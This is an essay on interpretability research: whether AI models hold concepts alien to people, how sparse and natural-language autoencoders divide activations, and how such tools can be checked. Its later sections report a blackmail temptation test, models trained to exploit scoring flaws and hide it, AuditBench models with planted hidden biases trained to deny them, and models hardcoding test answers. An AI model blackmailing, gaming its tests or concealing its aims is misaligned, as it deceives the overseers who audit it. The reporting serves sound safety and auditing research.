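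People have learned very strange concepts before. The blog post *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures* replies to a parable about trying to understand an ancient computer built by aliens. It argues that physics was such a computer, because space, time and matter turned out to be nothing like what people had assumed, and that physicists worked it out mostly by patient tinkering. Between 1900 and 1925, they used a makeshift theory of the orbits that electrons could occupy. Everyone admitted that it didn't make sense, but it roughly fitted the experiments. Werner Heisenberg then rearranged some of its numbers into a matrix and found a more unified explanation.

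Commenters on the post suggested that physics had been unusually easy because experiments are plentiful, theories are easy to check and the parts combine predictably, while neurons and genes often don't combine that way. One reply was that interpretability researchers have even more data and easier checks, though what they want to understand is messier. Another difference is that physicists invented their own concepts and kept the ones that worked. Their success shows how much human concepts can explain, but it can't show whether some things are beyond them, because we can't observe the theories that people will never find. Their success does suggest that researchers might predict a network well with their own concepts, even if the network's were different.

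### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a more direct test, because machines have outplayed every human at it for years. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the self-taught program AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that the preferred line was often better because of some concept, and that the concept corresponded to a direction in the network's activations. To find this direction, they looked for a list of numbers, v, that gave the preferred line a score at least as high as the inferior ones at every step. This means v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻, where z⁺ and z⁻ are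 the network's activations at the same step of the preferred line and an inferior one. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. Many lists may meet the condition, so they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which usually leaves most entries at zero.

The researchers first tried a simpler version of the method on concepts people had already labelled. In the layer they used most, the condition held in 99 per cent of new cases for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92 per cent for strategic themes and 76 per cent for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program. To find advanced concepts, they then used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 points apart, chose different moves.

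Schut and colleagues then filtered the concepts for teachability. They trained a student, an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero, on positions that exemplified a concept. They then checked whether it chose AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same kind, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts, but they link that figure to their choice of a student that agreed with AlphaZero less than a fifth of the time. It is therefore unclear how many concepts they dropped because they had no suitable student that lacked them, and how many because the student could not learn them.

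To filter for novelty, the researchers compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. For each group, they worked out a set of basic directions in the activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of human ones. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left by the earlier filter, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both. The test is indirect, because strong players might know a concept that seldom arises in human games.

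The teachability filter is the most important part of the study for anyone worried about alien concepts. It removed concepts that another version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples, so the grandmasters never saw these strong candidates for concepts that people could not learn either. Passing the filter also does not show that people can learn a concept, because the student network had the same design as its teacher. The grandmasters' results could show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but not that they can learn all or most of them.

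The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions or among the strongest players in the world. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores don't identify the players.

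| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages fit 12 puzzles in each test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the group improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the defences around the opposing king, then retreated it to the same square. In one continuation, this weakness made a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster, who called the idea "clever", had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before seeing AlphaZero's analysis and solved two of four new ones afterwards. Another concept involved valuing space on the board above captured pieces. One player found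 AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one. Schut and colleagues concluded that the lesson had not conveyed the concept.

Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so it is hard to say what caused the improvement. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have become used to the format, or learned that AlphaZero tends to choose unnatural moves, without learning any particular concept. The researchers did control for general learning when they taught the student network, by training it on random positions. They could have done the same with people by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions. However, the scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another.

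The concepts were mostly unusual combinations of familiar ideas. AlphaZero gave less weight than human players do to keeping valuable pieces, and it switched more readily from one side of the board to the other. The grandmasters could follow this because they already knew nearly all the ideas involved. The study is good evidence that superhuman skill does not have to involve unlearnable concepts, at least in a game that people have practiced for centuries.

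### New words for a machine's concepts

The grandmasters learned from puzzles, without names for what they were learning. Hewitt and colleagues think that people will need new words for machine concepts, much as chess players need words like "fork" and "pin". They also think that old words can mislead. If researchers find a neuron that tracks whether a text is positive or negative and call it a "sentiment neuron", they may assume that it tracks exactly what people mean by sentiment. Using a new word would help them remember that the two probably differ.

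To show how this might work, the researchers added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, and they adjusted only the lists for the new words, using pairs of better and worse answers. They trained one new word to produce varied answers. Without it, Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7 when told to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20 per cent chance of hitting a randomly chosen target. With the new word, its guesses varied much more.

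That experiment taught a human concept to a machine. To go the other way, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word for whatever distinguished the ones it scored highest. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, the answers used effusive, rich language and Gemma gave them an average of 3.8 out of 5. When they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good, the average was 3.2, and the published example was a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu. People did learn something about Gemma's standards from the word, but the difference in scores was small and the standards were not hard to understand.

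In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues measured how well such words work. They trained words for seven simple targets, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On average, a new word moved the model 92 per cent of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples.

The researchers also asked the model what its new words meant. They had trained one word to produce wrong answers, and the model fairly described those answers as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test such descriptions, they replaced each new word with a summary of the model's explanations and checked whether the model still behaved the same way. On average, the summaries produced 83 per cent of the target change in behaviour. But a model may be able to use a concept without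 being able to explain it. One new word made the model overuse "like", as intended, while the summary of its meaning produced only 32 per cent of the target change.

Single-word synonyms did worse, but one still made answers much shorter. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that the researchers had trained it to associate with one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because it seems to mean "brief" to the models but not to people.

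This use of "lack" is strange but easy to learn, so it isn't an alien concept in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. But two models can share a meaning for an ordinary word that their human readers would not guess, so labeling features with English words may mislead.

In the most ambitious test, the researchers wanted Gemma to produce answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. No simple human description covers such answers, but Gemma produced them 67 per cent of the time when the researchers used a new word, compared with 28 per cent when they put examples in the prompt instead. However, the researchers had defined the target themselves, and although Gemma learned it, nobody tested whether a person could.

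The replacement test has the same limitation. It shows that a description works on a model, and "lack" partly passed it even though the word told people nothing useful. Researchers could train a word for an alien concept, use it to make a model do more or less of something, and get a description that other models followed perfectly. They still wouldn't understand the concept, like one of Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds who had learned when to say "Gödel's theorem". To find out whether a description teaches people anything, researchers would have to test it on people, with a control group and without first removing the concepts that are hardest to teach.

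## Must a mind's workings divide into parts that can be named?

New words like those Hewitt and colleagues trained might help if a machine's concepts are separate things that only lack names. But a network's workings might not divide into separate things, or might divide equally well in many ways.

If a mind's features are like cells, researchers only have to find and name them. A cell's membrane keeps some chemicals in and others out whether or not anybody is looking, so two biologists working separately would draw its edge in the same place. But if features are like hills, the list of them depends partly on who draws it up. Hills are real, yet two mapmakers can disagree about whether a ridge with two tops is one hill or two, and a better survey wouldn't settle it.

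Neurons are clearly separate parts of a network, since each one computes its own number. But many neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain networks neuron by neuron, as researchers once hoped to do.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. In a layer with only two neurons, every activation is a point on a plane. The network could represent two features with one axis each, or three features with arrows pointing out from the centre, 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, the point lies along its arrow. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel out and the point sits at the centre, just as if none were active. The scheme therefore works only if few features are active at once. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of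 neurons, which leaves room for a great many directions that barely interfere with each other.

If Cammarata's doubts about superposition are justified, neurons may turn out to be the parts with clear edges after all. But most recent work still assumes superposition, and a sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo it. The method rests on two assumptions. Linearity means that each feature is a fixed direction and that an activation is the sum of its active features, each multiplied by a strength. Sparsity means that only a few features are active at a time. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out the procedure:

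1. Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one point in the network. Each recording is a list of numbers, x.
2. An encoder turns x into a longer list, f, with one strength for each feature: f = σ(Wx + b). W and b are learned numbers, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a learned constant, to get a reconstruction, x̂.
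4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to keep ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f) small. The first term measures the error in the reconstruction, and S(f) is a penalty that grows as more features become active. λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Leask and colleagues trained lists of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 Small, whose activations at the chosen point have 768 numbers. On average, 35 to 44 features were active at once. Researchers choose the length of the list and the weight of the penalty. The method returns a list whatever they choose, even for an untrained network.

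### Two exact descriptions of one activation

Suppose a two-neuron layer has the activation (3, 4), meaning 3 units along one axis and 4 along the other. If we turn the axes until one of them points at the activation, its coordinates become (5, 0), because 3² + 4² = 5². The network hasn't changed, and both descriptions are exact. The второй description has one nonzero coordinate instead of two, and its coordinates add up to 5 instead of 7, so anyone who prefers sparse descriptions will choose it. But that preference comes from the person describing the activation, because the activation itself gives no reason to choose either pair of axes.

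Other activations may have fewer active items on the original axes. For example, (4, 0) has one active item, but on the turned axes it becomes (2.4, −3.2), which has two. The better axes are the ones that need fewer active items for the most common activations.

A sparse autoencoder can also keep all of these directions, because its list can be longer than the number of axes. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A short list might have six features, one for each colour and shape, while a longer list might have nine, one for each combination. With the longer list, a blue square needs one active feature instead of two. In the numbers above, "blue" at 3 and "square" at 4 become "blue square" at 5. The penalty is lower for the nine-feature list, although this imaginary network works with six.

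### Do separately trained lists agree?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random numbers from which training started. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other and counted the pair as shared if their directions were within about 45 degrees of each other. Two random directions are unlikely to be that close, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they are nearly always close to perpendicular.

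Two lists of about 33,000 features from Pythia 160M, a small language model, had 42 per cent of their features in common. Two lists of about 131,000 features from the larger Llama 3 8B had 30 per cent in common. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Unshared features were harder to label on average, but some made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest match in the other list responded to fragments of longer words.

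The two lists may be different samples from a much longer list of real features, or they may divide the same activations differently. Sampling is plausible if Amodei is right that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. But two lists of 131,000 drawn at random from a billion would share only about 0.013 per cent of their features. An overlap of 30 per cent means that something in the model leads both autoencoders to learn many of the same directions.

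The overlap also depends on the tool. Earlier studies found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared in GPT-2, but they used shorter lists and an older autoencoder design. Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training raised the overlap and longer lists lowered it. They conclude that a list is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not an inventory of what the model truly uses.

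Leask and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. They call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of features that don't break down further. To test completeness, they moved features from a longer list into a shorter one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Of the 1,536 features in one list, 657 had no close match in a list of 768 because the shorter list had missed them, including one for the phrase "make sure".

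To see whether features break down further, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's features. The feature for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Another language model, given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the parts accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. Some of the remainder may be needed to tell Einstein apart from people like Max Planck, who was also a famous German scientist.

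Leask and colleagues tested only two models and no very large autoencoders. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, but they doubt that researchers will find them by making longer lists of features.

### What the lists leave out

Longer lists reduce the error, but slowly. Leask and colleagues' longest list for GPT-2 was 128 times as long as the shortest, and its average squared error was 58 per cent lower. Replacing the model's activations with zeros makes its predictions worse, and replacing them with the longest list's reconstructions instead avoided 98 per cent of that decline. The remaining error therefore matters little on ordinary text, though it could matter a great deal for some rare behaviour that hardly affects the average.

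Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They subtracted each reconstruction from the activation to get the error, then tried to predict that error from the activation with a linear formula. The formula predicted about half of the error overall, ranging from 15 to 72 per cent between autoencoders. They think this predictable part includes features that a longer list would pick up.

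The unpredictable part is more of a problem because, in the middle layers, its share of the activation stayed roughly the same as the lists grew, provided the number of active features didn't change. If that pattern continues, making the list longer will never eliminate it. New autoencoders trained on the unpredictable part also did worse and produced features that were harder to interpret. Some of it may still come from flaws in the autoencoders, because Engels and colleagues reduced it by using autoencoders from earlier layers. But it may also contain structure that isn't a sum of a few directions.

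### Circles and curved surfaces

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) describes structure of that kind. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie around a loop, and colours lie on a curved surface with hue running around it. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

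A loop has no particular number of parts. Someone could describe a position on it with two coordinates, on any pair of axes, or with seven features, one for each day of the week. Thirty features that each cover a short, overlapping stretch would also work. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as one reason why separately trained autoencoders disagree. It would also explain why researchers often get poor results when they strengthen a single feature, since that moves the activation in a straight line, off the loop. Bhalla and colleagues found that, in practice, autoencoders produce an untidy mixture of broad and local features.

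So features may be like hills, which people can divide up differently even though the landscape is the same for everyone. Bhalla and colleagues suggest treating the shapes as the basic units, and look for them by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. On artificial data, this method recovered the shapes they had put in. Real models are harder, because some features respond to parts of several shapes, and nobody has a list of the correct shapes to check the results against. Someone who knows about weeks can also easily recognise a loop of seven points as the days of the week, but a more capable mind might contain an equally definite shape that means nothing to the person who finds it.

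### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in English instead of using a list of features. One language model, the verbalizer, writes the description, and another, the reconstructor, turns it back into an activation. Researchers train the pair to make the reconstructed activation as close as possible to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that researchers first train both models on summaries Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Unlike a bare list, a sentence can describe how concepts relate, and nobody has to decide how many parts to look for.

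A description can identify an activation without being informative, as a barcode identifies a tin of soup. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts an experiment by a researcher named Chalnev, in which the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. Chalnev took the high score mainly as confirmation that the training had worked, not that the descriptions were good.

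The verbalizer might also use little of what is in the activation, and instead infer what text the model was reading and summarise that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with models each trained to conceal one word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The descriptions included the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. The prompts were the same for all three words and contained none of them, so a summary inferred from the prompt alone could not have produced three different answers.

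Other results are also encouraging. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B usually identified hidden attributes, such as an essay writer's native language, more accurately from descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations to form analogies of the kind "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the expected answer and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. So activations do seem to have parts that can be added and removed, at least for simple analogies.

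All of these tests use things that already have English names. A verbalizer always outputs English, so it would also produce a fluent description of an activation that English describes poorly.

### The words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic started from the words a model can say. They measured how a small change in an activation, h, affects the model's final layer, and averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J. The model already has another table, W, that turns its final layer into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, WJh therefore shows which words the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

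This method gives each word its own direction. The researchers call the activations that combine a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

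The J-space accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, but much of this sort of reasoning seems to depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues used another method to build representations of unspoken steps like "spider", then split each into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. The latter figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers kept the swap from spreading into the J-space.

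These directions come closer than anything in an autoencoder's list to having a boundary like a cell's membrane, because the network's own weights act on them differently from other directions. The next layer of neurons amplifies them about ten times as much as random directions in the middle of the network. Some of the attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, specialise in passing them on. When the researchers switched off the 1 per cent of heads that did this best, the rate at which the model could report a thought they had injected fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off random heads did not lower the rate.

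The J-space has no sharp boundary, though. Gurnee and colleagues admit that the limit of about 25 directions is somewhat arbitrary. There are also more words than axes, so different sets of words can combine to form the same activation, and only a preference for short combinations narrows the choice.

The other 90 per cent of the variation isn't necessarily mysterious, since most of the autoencoder features outside the J-space concern grammar and bookkeeping. Representations outside the J-space can also be useful. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must also have represented the language elsewhere, in a form the swap didn't affect.

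Whether harmful plans pass through the J-space matters to anyone checking a model's aims. In a test that tempted Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, "leverage" and "threat" appeared there before the model had written anything. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it runs outside the J-space, as writing in Spanish can. Their method also has trouble with concepts that have no single-word name. Even "prompt injection", a kind of attack on AI systems, comes out as two separate words. Some readings made no sense to them, and they can't say whether these were noise or concepts they failed to recognise, so a concept alien to us could be mistaken for noise.

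### Can researchers do without a unique division?

For many purposes, a mind's workings can be divided into named parts, and more than one division can be useful, just as a visitor can use both a street map and a contour map of the same town. Gurnee and colleagues could predict that "ant" would produce the answer 6 without deciding whether "spider" is one feature or several. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing how many parts to list based on the task.

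A complete list of features is harder to do without when the aim is to show that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and so confirm, for example, that it would never lie. But if about a third of the features in one list are missing from eight others, a list with no feature for lying is weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

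Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a trained network contains one true explanation of its own behaviour. They call an account faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. By itself, this test can't distinguish between (3, 4) and (5, 0), which describe the same activation. The next layer's use of the activation might settle the question. If some neurons there respond only to the first axis and others only to the second, the network is treating "blue" and "square" as separate, regardless of which description has the lower sparsity penalty.

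Researchers have also worked out a few complete algorithms that networks use, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several cases. In a 2023 example, Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned a kind of clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. It represented numbers as angles around circles and added the angles. Researchers could understand the method despite the circles, but the network did only one thing, and mathematicians already knew why the method works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks may also rely on memorised answers and "bags of faulty heuristics", which might have no tidy description.

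### Are more capable minds harder to divide?

There is very little evidence either way. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between lists in larger models, and Llama 3 8B has 50 times as many weights as Pythia 160M. But the Llama lists were also four times as long, and longer lists overlap less even for the same model. Neither model is anywhere near as capable as the people studying it. The remainder that Engels and colleagues found persisted as the autoencoders grew, but that doesn't show what happens as models become more capable.

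Gurnee and colleagues' results are weak evidence for the opposite view. Swapping an unspoken step such as "spider" changed the answer as intended in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which are more capable. Three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers say they do not know how the J-space changes with size.

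Training scores a network on its answers, so a tangled network can score as well as a tidy one. But a mind that can deal with unfamiliar problems has to use the same piece of knowledge in many ways. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in a model, that one swap changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the intended answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. This is still conjecture, but if general ability depends on reusable pieces like these, more capable minds might be easier to divide, though people might still have no names for the pieces.

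## How can a reading be checked when nobody knows what it should show?

When an interpretability tool returned "spider" for a question about legs and webs, researchers could tell that the reading made sense because they could work out the answer themselves. Someone studying a more capable mind would often have no independent answer to check the reading against. Early microscopists had a similar problem, since nobody could see a bacterium with the naked eye to check its image.

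### Why people came to trust microscopes

In 1800 the French anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. This was sensible, because the microscopes of the time mostly showed the faults of their own lenses. Even in the 1860s, people seriously debated whether certain globules they saw through microscopes were part of living material, but the globules turned out to be artefacts.

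Ian Hacking asked "Do we see through a microscope?" in 1981, and Franklin was still discussing the question in *Experimental Questions* (1993). Hacking's 1983 chapter *Microscopes* explains that microscopists, unlike those in Bichat's day, can now look at something whose appearance they already know. A manufacturer draws a large grid in pen and ink, writes a letter in each square, shrinks the drawing photographically and deposits metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but almost any kind of microscope shows the original squares and letters.

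They can also examine one specimen with instruments that work in unrelated ways. Electron microscopes show small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the dots were artefacts. He mounted slices of platelet on lettered grids to find the same spot again, and compared the electron images with those from a fluorescence microscope, which detects light that the stained specimen gives off. The dots were in the same places, and within five minutes he knew he was wrong. Hacking thinks it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated physical processes kept producing the same false pattern.

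Finally, microscopists can interfere with what they see. A biologist can push a fine glass needle through a cell wall, turn a screw, and watch the fluid ooze out at the chosen spot.

None of these checks requires anyone to know what the object is. Skaer could be sure that dense bodies were real without knowing what they did. The checks don't require the right theory of the instrument either. Physicists once reversed their account of how the field emission microscope forms its images of molecules, and everyone kept trusting the images. So if Cammarata is right that superposition was a mistake, some readings based on it might still survive, provided they pass checks like these.

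### Which of these checks work on a neural network?

Intervention looks like the easiest check to carry over from microscopy, because researchers can change any number in a network exactly and see how the output changes. They did this when they swapped a network's representation of Texas for its representation of California.

Independent agreement between instruments is harder to obtain in interpretability than in microscopy. If two tools each give a false reading in 1 case in 20, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1 case in 400. But if their errors have a common cause, both may be wrong in as many as 1 case in 20. Probes and sparse autoencoders start from the same activations and usually assume that a feature is a fixed direction. Researchers also tend to label features with language models trained on much the same text. Two such tools are more like two light microscopes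 with lenses from the same workshop than like an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope.

Talking to a model gives more independent evidence than reading its activations a second time. If an autoencoder suggests that a model has strong views on a subject, and the model then expresses them, the two results support each other. This check is weaker when the model recognises that it is being tested, or when its examiners can't tell what its behaviour means.

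Testing a tool on a known answer, as a microscope is tested on a known grid, is the check that depends most on the examiner, who has to supply the answer. People can plant a bias or a secret loyalty in a network and see whether a tool finds it, but they cannot deliberately plant a concept they are unable to form.

### Readable features from random numbers

It makes sense to look at an empty slide before trusting a microscope. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random numbers in place of the learned weights. For a sample of features, another language model described what each one responded to, then used that description to judge which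 marked words in new text had really activated the feature.

The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the test separated them better in the smallest models. The researchers also ran a control that turned each word into a new set of random numbers every time it appeared. This control scored close to chance, so the test can at least detect a complete lack of structure.

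A random network is only roughly like an empty slide, because the text passing through it has its own structure. If the network's random weights stay fixed, a rare word like "serendipitous" leaves a similar trace whenever it appears. An autoencoder can pick up that trace as a readable feature, even though the network has learned nothing. This resembles Olah's telescope, which showed the viewer the data rather than the instrument. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random networks create some of the structure themselves, but they don't settle which explanation matters more.

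They did find that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random models mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. The usual scores didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders have found anything extra in trained networks.

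Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the tool instead of the network. They trained autoencoders on ordinary language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, but kept some components at or near their random starting values. These constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for the readability of their features, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting known concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing the model's answers with features.

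The closest matches came from the mildest constraint, which let each feature's direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. Training could still move a direction that began at right angles to a real feature to 53 degrees from it. That is too far to count as a match by Paulo and Belrose's 45-degree standard, but much closer than chance. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. So training the directions helps, though less than the high scores of ordinary autoencoders might suggest.

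The editing result matters because intervention seemed to be the most readily available check on a network. In this test, researchers try to make a model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as that people in Paris speak French. They copy feature values from the model's processing of "Tokyo", and a training procedure chooses which of more than 70,000 features to copy. With so many to choose from, some combination may work even if few of the features mean anything individually. A needle will make a cell leak wherever it goes in, so the leak doesn't show that a biologist has labelled the cell's parts correctly. An edit is better evidence when researchers name the feature and predict its effect beforehand, as they did with Texas, than when they search for whatever features produce the effect.

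Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the scores, not judging sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder that clearly beat the random versions would have passed a useful test.

### How a tool can supply the readability

Random networks and random directions can produce readable features partly because several steps of the procedure favour readability. The sparsity penalty rewards features that are active in only a small share of the text, and the passages that activate such a feature are likely to have something in common. Korznikov and colleagues then give a language model up to 15 of the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask for a concise description, which the model will write even if no good one exists.

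A second copy of the language model uses a feature's description to predict which of 100 passages activate the feature. Half of them do. Suppose the feature stands for an alien concept that overlaps with the human concept of a deadline. The description "deadlines" might be right about all 50 passages that leave the feature inactive and 40 of the 50 that activate it. It would score 0.9, about the average for an ordinary autoencoder. The other 10 passages might be the only sign that the feature stands for something other than deadlines, but a researcher would probably attribute them to noise.

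Researchers may also discard readings they can't make sense of. When Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) prepared an autoencoder for use in audits in *AuditBench*, they had a language model judge whether the features active at each word shared a theme, and discarded the words where they didn't because they considered those readings likely to be noise. That is a reasonable way to make a noisy tool usable, and they may well be right about present models. But if a more capable mind grouped things in a way that made no sense to people, the same filter would remove the evidence of that grouping.

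### Planting something to find

The simplest equivalent of a known grid is artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 at a time to produce artificial activations. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features, and looked for the original directions among those features. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

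The directions they recovered were nearly all among the most common. A hidden aim that seldom affects a model's behaviour might correspond to a rare direction. The artificial data left out the correlations found between features in real networks, but the exercise still shows that a tool can describe most of what happens and miss most of the features. With a real network, nobody would have had the original list of features to check the results against.

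People can also plant a flaw in a working network. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an early "auditing game" in which one researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then tries to find what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah hoped that researchers who could reliably win this game would also be better at catching problems nobody had planted.

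In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. This is encouraging, but we can infer little about other models from four teams examining one.

AuditBench has 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or opposing AI regulation. In each model, Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each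 set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end, and one correct guess counted as a success.

The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best addition was a tool that had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, which raised the rate to 58 per cent without reading any activations. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained with documents and the weaker method of concealment, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training.

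Some of these failures came from misleading readings. The researchers tried to make models more honest by adding a pattern for honesty to their activations, but the altered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the investigator followed false leads. In other cases, the tool worked but the investigator didn't know how to interpret the result. Some models had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the test answers into their code. The autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

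There were also successes that resemble Skaer's experiment. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features for regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator then asked about AI laws until the bias appeared. The model's answers agreed with its activations. Other tools, including some that relied only on prompts, did even better on these models.

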